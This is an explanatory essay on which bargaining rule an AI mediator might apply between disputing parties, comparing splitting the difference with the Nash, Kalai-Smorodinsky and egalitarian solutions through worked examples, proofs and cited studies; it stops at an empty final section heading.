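# Which bargaining solution should an AI mediator implement between disputing parties?

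## What a mediator has to know before it can propose a fair deal

In mediation, a neutral third party helps people in a dispute reach their own agreement. The mediator may suggest terms but cannot impose them. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now interview the parties, look for trades and draft settlements. Whoever drafts a settlement also decides, knowingly or not, how much of the benefit goes to each side. Economists have studied that decision since 1950 as "the bargaining problem" and have several competing answers, called bargaining solutions. Each is a rule that picks one of the possible deals, given what each party gets if there is no deal.

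### Proposing and imposing

UNCITRAL (2018), the United Nations commission on trade law, drafted a model law on mediation for states to adopt. Under it, a mediator may propose a settlement at any stage but cannot impose one, and may not serve as arbitrator in the same dispute unless the parties agree. In its later notes for practitioners, UNCITRAL (2021) is a little more reserved and says the mediator may recommend terms if the parties ask for them. The parties can usually end the mediation whenever they like. The model law also requires the mediator to seek "fair treatment of the parties" when running the proceedings, but neither document contains a test for whether the terms themselves are fair.

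An arbitrator decides the case. The American Arbitration Association and its international arm, AAA-ICDR (2025), offer an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes that the parties argue on documents alone. The software drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews it, revises it where necessary and issues what the law firm Akin Gump, in *International Arbitration*, calls a "final, binding award".

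Any party can refuse a mediator's proposal, and will do so if it expects to do better without a deal, however fair the proposal looks. So a mediator needs to know how much each party values the possible deals and how that party would fare with no deal.

### The rule nobody states

A case in *AI Mediation*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, shows how easily a chatbot can propose a division without a stated reason. A landlord wanted $550,000 from the guarantor of a lease, who refused to pay more than $120,000. The mediator, Myer Sankary, asked ChatGPT for a number to propose, and it gave $275,000, exactly half of the landlord's demand. The midpoint between the two positions would have been $335,000, so the choice between these two simple formulas would shift $60,000 from one party to the other. The account gives no rule behind ChatGPT's figure. The parties agreed, without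 seeing the number, to accept it if they reached an impasse, which made ChatGPT's role rather close to an arbitrator's. They then settled by themselves at $270,000.

An AI can also follow a consistent rule that nobody wrote down. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web domain. Once a pair had agreed, an LLM interviewed each side in confidence and drafted a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted it, as they did in 65 of 75 pairs. The drafts added terms on matters such as payment dates and transfer fees, but left the agreed price unchanged in 73 of the 75. In effect, the system kept the division of money that the parties had negotiated and improved the other terms. That rule is sensible when either side can veto a change, but it doesn't help parties who have no agreement yet, because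 there is no price to preserve.

Asking a model for "the fairest" division also leaves open which standard of fairness it will apply. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested four models of the time. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to devise a division, they rarely chose one that minimised inequality, though people often do. When the same two models picked from a list of divisions, they consistently preferred the equal ones. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, put newer models in the position of one recipient among four and asked whether their share was acceptable or whether they would rather swap. They read the reasoning of three of the models and found that the standard of fairness depended mostly on the wording of the question, and much less on the properties of the division. A mediator whose standard changes with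 the phrasing of a prompt still applies a rule each time, but the parties cannot know which one or object to it.

Some developers state which bargaining solution their mediator uses. The founder of Mediator.ai, for example, wrote in a *Show HN* post that the service looks for the deal that the Nash solution, one of the classic rules, would select.

### Ana and Ben

Ana and Ben, two business partners, are dissolving their company. They have to divide the client contracts and the software, and they can split either asset in any proportion. A mediator asks each partner to spread 100 points over the two assets according to how much each asset matters to them. Ana gives the contracts 70 points and the software 30. Ben gives the contracts 40 and the software 60. If they fail to settle, a court will divide the business. After legal fees and delay, Ana expects the court's division to be worth 30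 points to her, and Ben expects it to be worth 10 to him.

These points measure utility, which is how much a party values an outcome, taking into account the party's attitude to risk. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which founded the field, took the idea from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who based utility on choices between gambles. On their approach, Ana's 70 means that she would be equally happy with the contracts for certain and with a gamble that offers a 70% chance of the whole business and a 30% chance of nothing. Likewise, she values going to court as much as a 30% chance of the whole business and a 70% chance of nothing.

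Hardly anyone thinks about gambles when filling in a points form, so real scores are rougher than this. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) reports an experiment in which human participants in a dispute over an online purchase spread 100 points over a refund, two negative reviews and an apology. A party's score was the sum of each issue's weight multiplied by how well the party did on that issue, from zero to one. When the participants restated their priorities after the dispute, the new ranking agreed only moderately with the old one (an average correlation of 0.58).

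Adding up values also assumes that the issues do not interact. If the software is nearly useless without the contracts it serves, both together are worth more to Ana than the sum of their separate values. *The Bargaining Problem* makes the same assumption "for simplicity" in its example, a barter of books, pens and toys. Simple addition is enough for Ana and Ben. When issues do interact, the mediator's search is harder, and *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) has the mediator question the parties in rounds instead of collecting a full list of values at the start.

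### From possible deals to the frontier

Let x be the share of the contracts that goes to Ana and y her share of the software, each between 0 and 1. Ben gets the rest. Their utilities are then

u₁ = 70x + 30y for Ana, and

u₂ = 40(1 − x) + 60(1 − y) for Ben.

Every choice of x and y yields one pair of utilities (u₁, u₂). S is the set of all pairs the parties can reach. By convention, S also includes any pair worse than an available deal, since people can always throw value away. The disagreement point, d = (d₁, d₂), is the pair they get if they do not settle, here (30, 10). A party's gain from a deal is its utility from the deal minus its utility at d, so Ana gains u₁ − d₁ and Ben gains u₂ − d₂.

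| Outcome | Ana's points | Ben's points |
|---|---|---|
| Ben takes everything | 0 | 100 |
| Ana takes the software, Ben the contracts | 30 | 40 |
| Each takes half of both assets | 50 | 50 |
| Ana takes the contracts, Ben the software | 70 | 60 |
| Ana takes everything | 100 | 0 |
| Court | 30 | 10 |

Court is a bad outcome for both Ana and Ben. Even if each took the asset he or she cares about less, Ana would do no worse than in court and Ben would do 30 points better. Court is also their outside option, the best each could get by leaving the talks, although theorists sometimes distinguish the outside option from the disagreement point.

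Two of the rows show that both partners can do better than an even split, even though it looks fair. Halving both assets gives each partner 50 points, while giving Ana the contracts and Ben the software gives her 70 and him 60. The extra value is a joint gain, which arises when each party gives way on what it cares about less. If they start from the even split and Ben trades a tenth of the contracts for a tenth of the software, Ana gains 7 points and loses 3, so she is up 4. Ben loses 4 and gains 6, so he is up 2. After five such swaps, Ana has no software left to trade, Ben has no contracts, and their scores have risen from (50, 50) to (70, 60).

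The same argument applies to any deal that leaves Ana with some software and Ben with some contracts. Both would gain from a swap, so no mediator should propose such a deal. The remaining deals form the Pareto frontier, where no change can help one party without hurting the other.

The frontier starts at (0, 100), where Ben owns everything. Giving Ana one point's worth of contracts takes 40/70 of a point, or about 0.57, from Ben, while giving her one point's worth of software takes 60/30, or 2 points. The contracts should therefore move first, along the line u₂ = 100 − (4/7)u₁, until Ana has all of them at (70, 60). After that only software is left to transfer, so Ben loses 2 points for each point Ana gains, along the line u₂ = 200 − 2u₁, until she owns everything at (100, 0). The frontier is made up of these two straight segments, which meet at a corner at (70, 60).

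People often miss joint gains. Yang and Nyarko cite an analysis of 32 earlier studies in which, on issues where both parties wanted the same outcome, they failed to get it in about one agreement in five. This happens partly because parties are wary of revealing their priorities. If Ana admits that she cares little about the software, Ben may take it and offer nothing in return, so she keeps quiet, and he does the same about the contracts. A mediator who hears both sides privately can avoid this problem. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), Bergen and Kraus built an LLM system that interviews a party alone before the talks to learn which issues matter most to it. AI systems can miss joint gains too. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of LLM agents negotiated over shared resources that they needed for different projects. The agents asked for identical amounts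 in 12.5% of rounds, and in nearly half of those rounds the outcome was worse than one they could have reached together.

Limiting the choice to deals on the frontier rules out waste but still leaves the mediator many options. Ana will refuse anything below 30 and Ben anything below 10, which leaves every deal on the frontier between (30, 82.9) and (95, 10). Ana gets three-sevenths of the contracts and no software at the first end, and all of the contracts and five-sixths of the software at the second. Both deals are efficient, and neither partner would do better in court than under either one.

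### Whether Ana's points equal Ben's

The deal at (70, 60) adds up to 130 points and the equal split adds up to 100, but these sums are meaningful only if a point is worth the same to both partners. Hale and Gratch use sums like these to measure success, adding the two disputants' scores into "joint points". The partners' answers don't show that their points are worth the same, because each partner had 100 points to spend only because the form gave them 100. If the company is Ana's whole livelihood and a sideline for Ben, their answers won't show it.

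*The Bargaining Problem* makes this freedom explicit. If u describes a person's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a. Setting the disagreement point to zero fixes b but leaves a undetermined. Suppose Ana's points add up to 300 instead of 100, with 210 for the contracts and 90 for the software. Her preferences have not changed. The swaps that helped both partners still help both, and the same divisions of the assets lie on the frontier. But the largest total now comes from giving Ana everything (300, against 270 when Ben keeps the software), so Ben loses the software only because Ana's units changed. Any rule that depends on whether the two partners have gained *equally* has the same problem.

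A common unit of utility would justify treating the points as equal. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) proposes one in response to an old complaint by the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa that "we do not seem to have any 'outside thing'" against which to measure two people's utilities. If an extra unit of some good adds the same fixed amount to each person's utility, whatever else that person has, then that good can serve as the common unit. Money is the obvious candidate for Ana and Ben, as long as neither person's wealth changes enough to alter how much an extra dollar matters to them.

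This gives a mediator a modest basis for comparison. Caradonna and Raines say they are not measuring how satisfied anyone feels. The unit is also not always unique. One option, relative utilitarianism, scales everybody's utility to the same range before adding, much as the 100-point form does. Other units can fit the same preferences but recommend different outcomes, so somebody has to choose between them on economic or moral grounds. A mediator that uses the 100-point scale has therefore already made a small decision about fairness before applying any bargaining rule.

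### Four candidate rules

Splitting the difference settles halfway between the two parties' positions. The Nash solution picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained, and makes that fraction as large as possible. The egalitarian solution gives both parties the same gain in points, and makes that gain as large as possible.

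Unlike the egalitarian solution, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions do not need Ana's points to be comparable with Ben's, because they are scale invariant. Changing the units of one party's utilities does not change the chosen deal. But the mediator still needs a lot of information to find these solutions. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) proves that if a mediator can learn only which direction of change from the current deal each party likes best, no method can find either solution in every standard bargaining problem.

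## The case for splitting the difference

"Splitting the difference" can mean several calculations, which often give different answers to the same dispute. Suppose a designer is suing a client over an unpaid invoice. She expects to get 4,000 from going to court, after legal fees. The client expects court to cost him 7,000, including the judgment and his own fees. In the talks, she demands 9,000 and he offers 3,000.

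In everyday haggling, people usually mean the midpoint of the two demands. If D is her demand and O is his offer, the mediator proposes

(D + O)/2 = (9,000 + 3,000)/2 = 6,000.

Economists often mean the midpoint of the reservation values, the worst terms each party would accept. The designer will refuse anything below r₁ = 4,000 and the client will refuse to pay more than r₂ = 7,000, so the mediator proposes

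(r₁ + r₂)/2 = (4,000 + 7,000)/2 = 5,500.

The phrase can also mean cutting every issue in half, whatever the parties have asked for and whatever they could get elsewhere. If sₖ is one party's share of issue k, then

sₖ = 1/2 for every k.

For Ana and Ben, splitting the difference means x = y = 1/2. In the designer's case, the only issue is the sum she claims, and half of it is 4,500. ChatGPT's figure for the landlord and the guarantor was also a midpoint.

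A mediator that promises to meet in the middle must therefore tell the parties which midpoint it will use. It can see their demands, but their reservation values are private, and both parties have reasons to misreport them.

### Why people settle halfway

The midpoint of demands is attractive mainly because anyone can check it. Both parties know both numbers, and nobody has to fill in a points form or describe their attitude to risk. Computers could apply the rule long before language models existed. Burchetta and Brofman (2001), in *Computerized dispute resolution system and method*, patented a system for the company Cybersettle in which a claimant enters a series of secret demands and an insurer a series of secret offers. The program compares these numbers in pairs, using no other information about either side. If a pair is close enough (less than $5,000 apart, in one version), the claim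 settles, and the program can set the payment at the midpoint.

The midpoint is also a natural place to stop. In most negotiations, both parties would accept a range of deals rather than walk away, and each suspects this of the other. Neither has a good reason to hold out for one figure in that range over the figure next to it. The economist Schelling (1980) argued that the parties therefore look for a point that stands out, where neither expects the other to retreat any further. Someone who comes down from 60% to 50% can stand firm there, but someone who comes down to 49% looks likely to keep conceding. The argument for stopping halfway may be no stronger than "If not here, where?", but there is not even that argument for stopping at a neighbouring figure.

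Real negotiations support this to a fair extent. *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) examines sequences of offers from seven settings, including used cars, eBay, trade tariffs and insurance claims for injuries. In all seven, offers clustered at the midpoint of the two most recent offers. People were also more likely to accept a midpoint offer than one slightly better for them. In the injury claims, the setting closest to mediation, only about 4% of offers were midpoints, but the other side was about 22 percentage points more likely to accept one than the pattern for nearby offers would predict. The published version, *Splitting the Difference in Incomplete-Information Bargaining* (2024), also finds that midpoint offers are less likely to make the other side walk away. These findings mostly compare offers that people chose to make, so some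 of the effect may come from the kind of negotiator who offers the midpoint.

It is a little odd that people treat this midpoint as fair, since the offers need not match what either party would really accept. Keniston and colleagues suggest an explanation. Suppose a seller asks for $100, the buyer refuses and offers $50, and the seller refuses that. Judging only by these refusals, the seller can think the item may be worth up to $100 to the buyer, and the buyer can think the seller may accept as little as $50. Both can then regard the $50 between the two offers as the most there might be to share, and a price of $75 shares it equally, though the real surplus may be quite different.

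In *Compromises and Fairness*, the philosopher Räikkä (2024) defends splitting the difference on moral grounds. Two hikers find eight bottles of champagne. One sincerely believes she should have all eight because she appreciates champagne more, and the other believes they should have four each. A passer-by asked for a fair compromise proposes six and two, so each gives up two bottles. Räikkä accepts that four each would be the right division. But the passer-by could misjudge which division is right, and splitting the difference lets her treat the two claims equally without ruling on either.

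Räikkä also considers an objection from Peter Jones and Ian O'Flynn. Suppose A contributed three-quarters of the work on something and B one quarter, and each demands 75% of the proceeds. Splitting the difference gives them half each, so B profits from a false belief about what B deserves. Räikkä replies that it sometimes makes sense to take sincere mistakes into account, but doesn't claim to refute the objection. This defence depends heavily on the parties being sincere. The passer-by knows that both hikers mean what they say, but a mediator usually doesn't know whether the parties do. A party who knows that the mediator will split the difference also has a strong reason to open with an extreme demand.

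Schelling thought an even split seems fair only when we have no facts by which to judge it unfair, such as who needs the money more or who has the better legal claim. This limits how far an AI mediator can rely on the midpoint, because a mediator that has interviewed both parties about their priorities and their prospects in court has some of those facts.

### Arbitrators and the split baby

Many arbitrators reject the idea that they split the difference, or "split the baby", as lawyers put it. On its website, AAA-ICDR cites a 2018 study of its awards in disputes between businesses, which found that arbitrators decided "clearly in favor of one party" in over 94.5% of cases. Boyle and Lewin (2019), in *ADR Does Not Mean Splitting the Baby*, give the numbers behind the claim. The study covered 2,547 cases with money claims that arbitrators decided in 2017:

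| Share of the claim awarded | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| 61–100% | nearly 57% |
| 41–60% | 5.5% |
| 0–40% | over 37% |

If awards were spread evenly between nothing and the full claim, about a fifth of them would fall in the middle band. Only 5.5% did, so these arbitrators do seem to avoid awarding about half of the claim. But the study's definition of a clear win or loss is too broad. A company that claims $1 million counts as a clear loser if it receives $400,000 and a clear winner if it receives $610,000. The study also compares awards only with the claim, not with the respondent's position. If a respondent admits owing 40% of the claim, the midpoint between the two sides is 70%. An arbitrator who awards 70% has split the difference, but the table still classifies the award as decisive.

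The association had a commercial reason to publish the figure. Boyle and Lewin were answering a RAND poll of 121 corporate lawyers, in which more than 70% thought arbitrators less likely than a judge or jury to rule strongly for one side. *Beyond Baby-Splitting* cites an older survey in which 49.7% of general counsel at Fortune 1000 companies gave compromise awards as one reason for not using arbitration. In a 2012 survey discussed on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog (2012), arbitrators reported split awards in 5% of their cases, about a quarter of the rate that parties and their advocates reported.

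This is weak evidence against splitting the difference in mediation, because the companies in the AAA-ICDR study wanted a ruling on who was right, which a mediator doesn't give. The figures also leave out disputes that the parties settled before an award. They do suggest that people don't always see a compromise as the fair result. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, quotes the AAA-ICDR statement to support the view that fairness requires equal consideration of each party, which need not lead to equal outcomes.

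### When every rule gives 5,500

The midpoint of reservation values has a better claim to fairness than the midpoint of demands, because it divides what the parties gain by settling. Nalebuff (2023), in *Split the Pie*, defends it with an example. Anju can earn $50 in interest on her own and Bharat $400, but they earn $750 if they pool their money. Pooling creates an extra $300, and both parties are equally necessary to create it, so Nalebuff gives each of them $150. Anju ends up with $200 and Bharat with $550. Bharat would reject an even split of the $750, because his $375 would be less than he could earn alone.

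The designer and her client together gain 3,000 by staying out of court, and a payment of 5,500 leaves each of them 1,500 better off. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, gives a similar example of a house whose owner would take £50,000 and whose buyer would pay £70,000. If both are equally impatient, they will probably split the difference and agree on £60,000. But if the buyer is desperate and the owner is in no hurry, Muthoo expects a price near £69,000. A mediator that proposes the midpoint anyway protects the impatient party from the effects of its impatience, which may be a good thing, but the patient party may well hold out for more.

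In a dispute like the designer's, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all give this midpoint. Let p be the payment, and assume for now that each party's utility is linear in money. The designer gains p − 4,000 and the client gains 7,000 − p, so their gains add to 3,000 whatever the payment. On a graph of the gains, the Pareto frontier is a straight line from (0, 3,000) to (3,000, 0).

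- For the Nash solution, the product (p − 4,000)(7,000 − p) is largest when the two gains are equal, because their sum is fixed. Each party gains 1,500 and p = 5,500.
- Either party could gain at most 3,000, and the largest fraction of that which both can have is one half, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also gives them 1,500 each.
- The gains are equal only at 1,500 each, which is therefore the egalitarian solution too.

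The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions agree whenever the frontier is a straight line, even if the designer's utility is measured in other units. The egalitarian solution agrees with them only because both parties count their gains in the same money. So when parties with similar attitudes to risk are dividing a single sum of money, a mediator doesn't need to choose among the three solutions. It can halve the gap between the reservation values, provided it can find out what they are.

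The rules no longer agree when the parties have different attitudes to risk. Suppose the designer is short of cash and would be just as happy with a guaranteed gain of 750 as with a coin toss between 3,000 and nothing, which fits a utility equal to the square root of her gain. The client still cares only about the average result. The Nash solution now falls to 5,000, the value of p that maximizes √(p − 4,000) × (7,000 − p). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution falls to about 5,150. The egalitarian answer depends on how the mediator converts her utility into his. Only the simple midpoint stays at 5,500, which in this case is the best of these figures for the designer, the more cautious party.

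The rules also give different results when payments are capped. Suppose both parties again treat money in the ordinary way, but the client can raise only 5,000 for a settlement, although a court could make him pay more over time. He then can't pay the midpoint of 5,500. The Nash solution sets the payment at the limit of 5,000. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution sets it at 4,750, which gives each party three-quarters of the most they could gain, now 1,000 for the designer and still 3,000 for the client. Strictly equal gains would be 1,000 each, but the client would have to pay 5,000 and then throw away 1,000 of his 2,000 gain.

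### What halving costs Ana and Ben

Ana and Ben value the two assets differently, so their frontier bends at (70, 60), and splitting the difference leaves both with less than they could get. Halving both assets puts them at (50, 50), which is 20 points better than court for Ana and 40 better for Ben, so both might well accept. But at (70, 60), she would gain 40 points over court and he would gain 50.

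Splitting the difference between opening demands or reservation values is also inefficient here. If both partners open by demanding the whole business, the midpoint of their demands is again half of each asset. The worst efficient deal Ana would accept is (30, 82.9), and the worst Ben would accept is (95, 10). Halfway between those deals, Ana gets five-sevenths of the contracts and five-twelfths of the software. This split is worth 62.5 points to her and about 46.4 to Ben, so both would still do better at (70, 60). The average of two efficient deals is also efficient when the frontier is straight, but it can fall well inside a bent frontier.

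An experiment in *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2023) shows that negotiating issues together can lead to better outcomes. Pairs of people bargained over three items, on average only half of which were worth trading. Some pairs could name a price for any combination of items, while others had to price each item separately. The researchers told some pairs the total value at stake, but not which items it came from. With that information, pairs who could combine items did nearly as well as pairs who knew everything, while pairs who had to price items separately did about as badly as pairs who knew nothing. Bochet and colleagues advise negotiators against settling the easy issues first, because early agreement on part of a deal makes it harder to negotiate the whole.

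The successful pairs in the experiment first worked out what belonged in the bundle, then met halfway on the price of the whole thing. A mediator could do the same by finding the package that creates the most value and then splitting the gain with a cash payment. But Ana and Ben have only the contracts and the software to divide, with no cash to even out the shares. Every change in the package therefore changes both the total value and who gets it, so the mediator needs a rule that can weigh the two together.

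## The case for the Nash solution

The Nash solution weighs the size of the gains and their division together. Among the deals that leave neither party worse off than at the disagreement point, it picks the one with the largest product of gains,

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

If one party gains nothing, the product is zero, however well the other does. For Ana and Ben, the largest product is at (70, 60), where she gains 40 and he gains 50. Halving both assets gives only 20 × 40 = 800. Moving along the frontier in either direction lowers the product too:

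| Change from (70, 60) | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 50 | 2,000 |
| Ana gets a tenth of the software | 43 | 44 | 1,892 |
| Ana gets half of the software | 55 | 20 | 1,100 |
| Ben gets a tenth of the contracts | 33 | 54 | 1,782 |
| Ben gets half of the contracts | 5 | 70 | 350 |

Under the Nash solution, a small transfer is worth making only if it raises one party's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's. Neither a point more nor a point less for Ana meets this condition. One more point raises her gain by 2.5% but lowers Ben's by 2 points, or 4%. One point less lowers her gain by 2.5% and raises Ben's by only about 1.1%. Percentages don't depend on units, so if Ana's points add up to 300 instead of 100, every product triples and the same deal still has the highest one.

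Nash worked through a barter in which Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. The product of their gains is largest when Bill keeps only the box, Jack keeps only the hat, and they trade everything else. Bill then gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill also kept the ball, he would gain 14 and Jack 4, for a product of 56. Bill's units of utility aren't comparable with Jack's, so gains of 12 and 5 don't show that Bill got the better deal.

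### Four conditions

Nash didn't start from the product. He wrote down conditions that any reasonable solution should meet and proved that only one rule meets them all. Ozdaglar (2005), in *Lecture 15*, a set of notes for a game theory course at MIT, lists four:

- Efficiency: the deal lies on the Pareto frontier. This excludes halving both assets.
- Symmetry: if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally. Two people who value money in the same way and get nothing without a deal should split $100 into $50 each.
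- Scale invariance: a change in one party's units does not change the deal, as with Ana's 300 points.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing deals that the rule did not choose does not change its choice. If a licence forbids Ana to own any of the software, she should still get the contracts and Ben the software.

Symmetry can be read in two ways. Nash said it expresses "equality of bargaining skill", an assumption about the parties' strength. Ozdaglar says an agreement should not discriminate between parties whom nobody can tell apart, which sounds much more like fairness.

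The last condition has attracted the most criticism. Nash argued that two people who consider a deal fair should be willing to promise not to pursue certain other deals, and that the promise should not change their minds. That seems reasonable for Ana and Ben if the forbidden deals were never serious candidates. But the licence also removes Ana's best possible outcomes, and a mediator might think these affect what she can fairly ask for. *Fair Bargains*, a paper on distributive justice and Nash's theory, accepts the condition as a plausible test of rational individual choice but says it is hard to see as "a compelling requirement of fair arbitration". It quotes the game theorist Ken Binmore, who thought some authors had misunderstood Nash's motives. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the condition because, under the Nash solution, a party can lose when the available deals improve in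 its favour.

### Why only the product meets all four

We can follow the short proof using Ana and Ben's numbers. Suppose a rule meets all four conditions. Scale invariance allows a change of units, so we can divide Ana's gains by 40 and Ben's by 50. The deal at (70, 60) then gives each a gain of 1.

In these units, no available deal has gains that add up to more than 2. The sum is about 1.46 at Ben's end of the frontier, where Ana gains nothing, rises to 2 at the corner, and falls to about 1.63 at Ana's end. The limit of 2 holds in every bargaining problem if the units are chosen so that the deal with the largest product of gains gives each party 1. For example, if a deal with gains of 1.8 and 0.4, which add up to 2.2, were also available, then mixing one part of it with nine parts of the original deal would give gains of 1.08 and 0.94. Their product is about 1.015, which is more than 1,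 so the original deal would not have had the largest product.

We can enclose all the deals Ana and Ben can reach in a larger, imaginary set of deals shaped like a square, with one side along the line where their gains add up to 2. The square is symmetric, so swapping the two parties' gains always gives another point inside it. The rule must therefore choose equal gains from the square to satisfy symmetry, and since efficiency requires those gains to add up to 2, each party gains 1.

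Finally, we remove the deals in the square that Ana and Ben cannot reach. The chosen deal is still there, so by the independence condition the rule must still choose it. In the original units, that deal gives Ana a gain of 40 and Ben a gain of 50.

The product rule itself meets the conditions. Raising one gain without lowering the other never lowers the product. Swapping identical parties leaves the product unchanged. A change of units multiplies every product by the same number, which keeps their order the same, and removing a deal that wasn't chosen doesn't affect which deal is chosen.

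The step with the mixture relies on Nash's assumption that the parties can agree to a lottery between any two deals, which makes every mixture available. Ana and Ben can mix deals without a lottery because they can divide each asset in any proportion, but parties who dispute something indivisible may need one.

### What patient bargainers would agree

A second argument for the Nash solution is based on how people would reach a deal, which the four conditions don't cover. In a game that the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed in 1982, two people take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money. Whoever hears a proposal can accept it, which ends the game, or refuse it and make the next one. The game has no final round, but each round of delay multiplies the value of any later deal by δ, a number a little below 1.

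Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, present a proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton that the game has only one outcome if neither player makes threats it would not carry out. Suppose the players are dividing a sum of 1 and have the same δ. M is the most that a proposer could end up with, and m is the least. A player who refuses becomes the next proposer, so refusing is worth at most δM. The current proposer can therefore offer slightly more than δM and keep the rest, so m is at least 1 − δM. Refusing is also worth at least δm, so M is at most 1 − δm. Both can be true only if M and m equal 1/(1 + δ). When δ is 0.9, the first proposer gets about 53% and the other player accepts 47% at once. As δ approaches 1, the advantage of going first disappears and the players split the money evenly.

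An even split of money doesn't distinguish the Nash solution from its rivals, but the game can also be played over a payoff frontier that isn't a straight line, where the solutions can differ. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) proved in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* that the game's outcome approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible, whether the players dislike delay or fear that the talks will break down.

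Suppose that each time Ana or Ben refuses a proposal, there is a 10% chance that the talks collapse and they go to court. Each will offer the other exactly what refusing would be worth to that person. Ana would propose a gain of 41.9 for herself and 46.2 for Ben. Ben would propose 37.7 for Ana and 51.3 for himself. Ben would accept 46.2 because refusing would give him a 90% chance of getting 51.3, which is worth the same. Ana would accept 37.7 for the same reason.

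Both proposals have a product of about 1,935, because going from Ana's proposal to Ben's multiplies her gain by 0.9 and divides his by 0.9. The proposals lie on either side of the deal with the largest product, and they move closer together as the risk of collapse falls. With a 1% risk, Ana would propose gains of 40.2 for herself and 49.6 for Ben, and Ben would propose 39.8 for her and 50.1 for himself. As the risk approaches zero, both proposals approach the deal with the largest product, in which Ana gains 40 and Ben gains 50.

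A mediator that cannot impose terms has a practical reason to propose the Nash solution if the parties would reach it by themselves after enough haggling. Proposing it at the start saves them the haggling, and neither can expect to do better by holding out. But this reasoning requires that both parties know each other's preferences and are equally patient. Ozdaglar shows that if they are impatient at rates r₁ and r₂, the first party's share of a sum of money approaches r₂/(r₁ + r₂). For example, if Ana is twice as impatient as Ben, her share approaches a third.

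The outcome also depends on the kind of cost that delay imposes. If each party pays a fixed amount for every round of delay, Binmore and colleagues report in their 1989 survey, the party with the lower cost takes the entire surplus when it proposes first. Lawyers' monthly bills look more like a fixed cost than a shrinking sum, so it's not obvious that real disputants would move towards the Nash solution. With three parties, almost any division can be stable. Binmore and colleagues also warn that this kind of theory has only "peripheral relevance" to how a reasonable arbiter would settle a dispute, since it tries to predict what bargainers will do.

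### What caution costs

The best-known objection to the Nash solution is that it gives less to the party who is more afraid of risk. Suppose two people divide $100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. One has a utility of x for x dollars, and the other, who is more cautious, has a utility of √y for y dollars. The mediator maximises

x√y, where x + y = 100.

The product of the two utilities is largest at x = 66.7 and y = 33.3. At an even split, moving a dollar to the first person raises their utility by 2% and lowers the cautious person's by only about 1%, so the product keeps rising as more money moves, until the percentage gain equals the percentage loss. The designer who was short of cash lost 500 from her settlement in the same way.

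Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved the general result in 1981. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) restates it: replacing one party with someone more averse to every risk always improves the other party's outcome. The result also holds for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, although that solution gives the cautious person in this example slightly more, $38.2.

Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, ask why attitudes to risk should affect the division when both people will receive a fixed sum. The result also seems unfair if people are cautious because they are poor, since a mediator would then be giving less to the party who needs the money more.

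Defenders of the Nash solution reply that there is a risk that the talks will fail. Rubinstein, Safra and Thomson redefined the solution in *On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution* (1992) in a way that brings out this reasoning. As Grant and Kajii describe it in *A cardinal characterization of the Rubinstein-Safra-Thomson axiomatic bargaining theory*, the new definition starts from each party's preferences over lotteries that include the disagreement outcome.

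In the example, suppose the two people are about to agree on $50 each, but the first demands $60, at a 15% risk of ending the talks. The demand is worth making because an 85% chance of $60 is worth $51 to that person. The cautious person would rather accept $40 than face the same risk by insisting on $50, so the first person can get more than half. Such demands stop working once the split reaches $66.7 and $33.3. If the first person then demands $75, the cautious one will run a risk of up to 13% to keep $33.3 rather than accept $25, while the first will run a risk of only 11% to get the $75.

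This reply explains the result well as a prediction, and it gives a mediator some reason to worry that the bolder party will reject an even split. It is less convincing as a defence of the division's fairness. Volij and Winter also point out that the chance of failure doesn't appear in Nash's original model. A good mediator reduces that chance, so it seems odd for its proposal to give the cautious party less because of it.

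The effect is also less general than the theorem suggests. According to Rausser and Simon, it depends mostly on how much a party fears breakdown and other very bad outcomes, so someone can be more cautious about nearly all other risks and still be a tougher bargainer. The effect can even reverse when the deals are risky. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, consider agreements that might leave a party worse off than no agreement. A cautious party needs better terms before it will sign such an agreement, and the Nash solution provides them. This could apply to a partner who accepts a share of uncertain future profits and some liability for losses.

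Volij and Winter show that the result also depends on the theory of utility. In the standard theory, one curve describes both a person's caution and how quickly extra money loses value to them. In Menahem Yaari's alternative, each dollar counts the same, and caution changes how people weigh probabilities. If both parties are cautious in Yaari's sense, becoming more cautious does not change their shares.

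The problem depends largely on how the mediator asks about preferences. It disappears if the mediator treats a dollar as equally valuable to both parties, which Nash considered a good approximation when the sums are small enough. The corner in Ana and Ben's frontier partly protects them from the problem. The Nash solution would not change if Ana's utility were the square root of her present gain, but if Ben's were the square root of his, he would have to give Ana about a ninth of the software.

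### The arbitrator's coin

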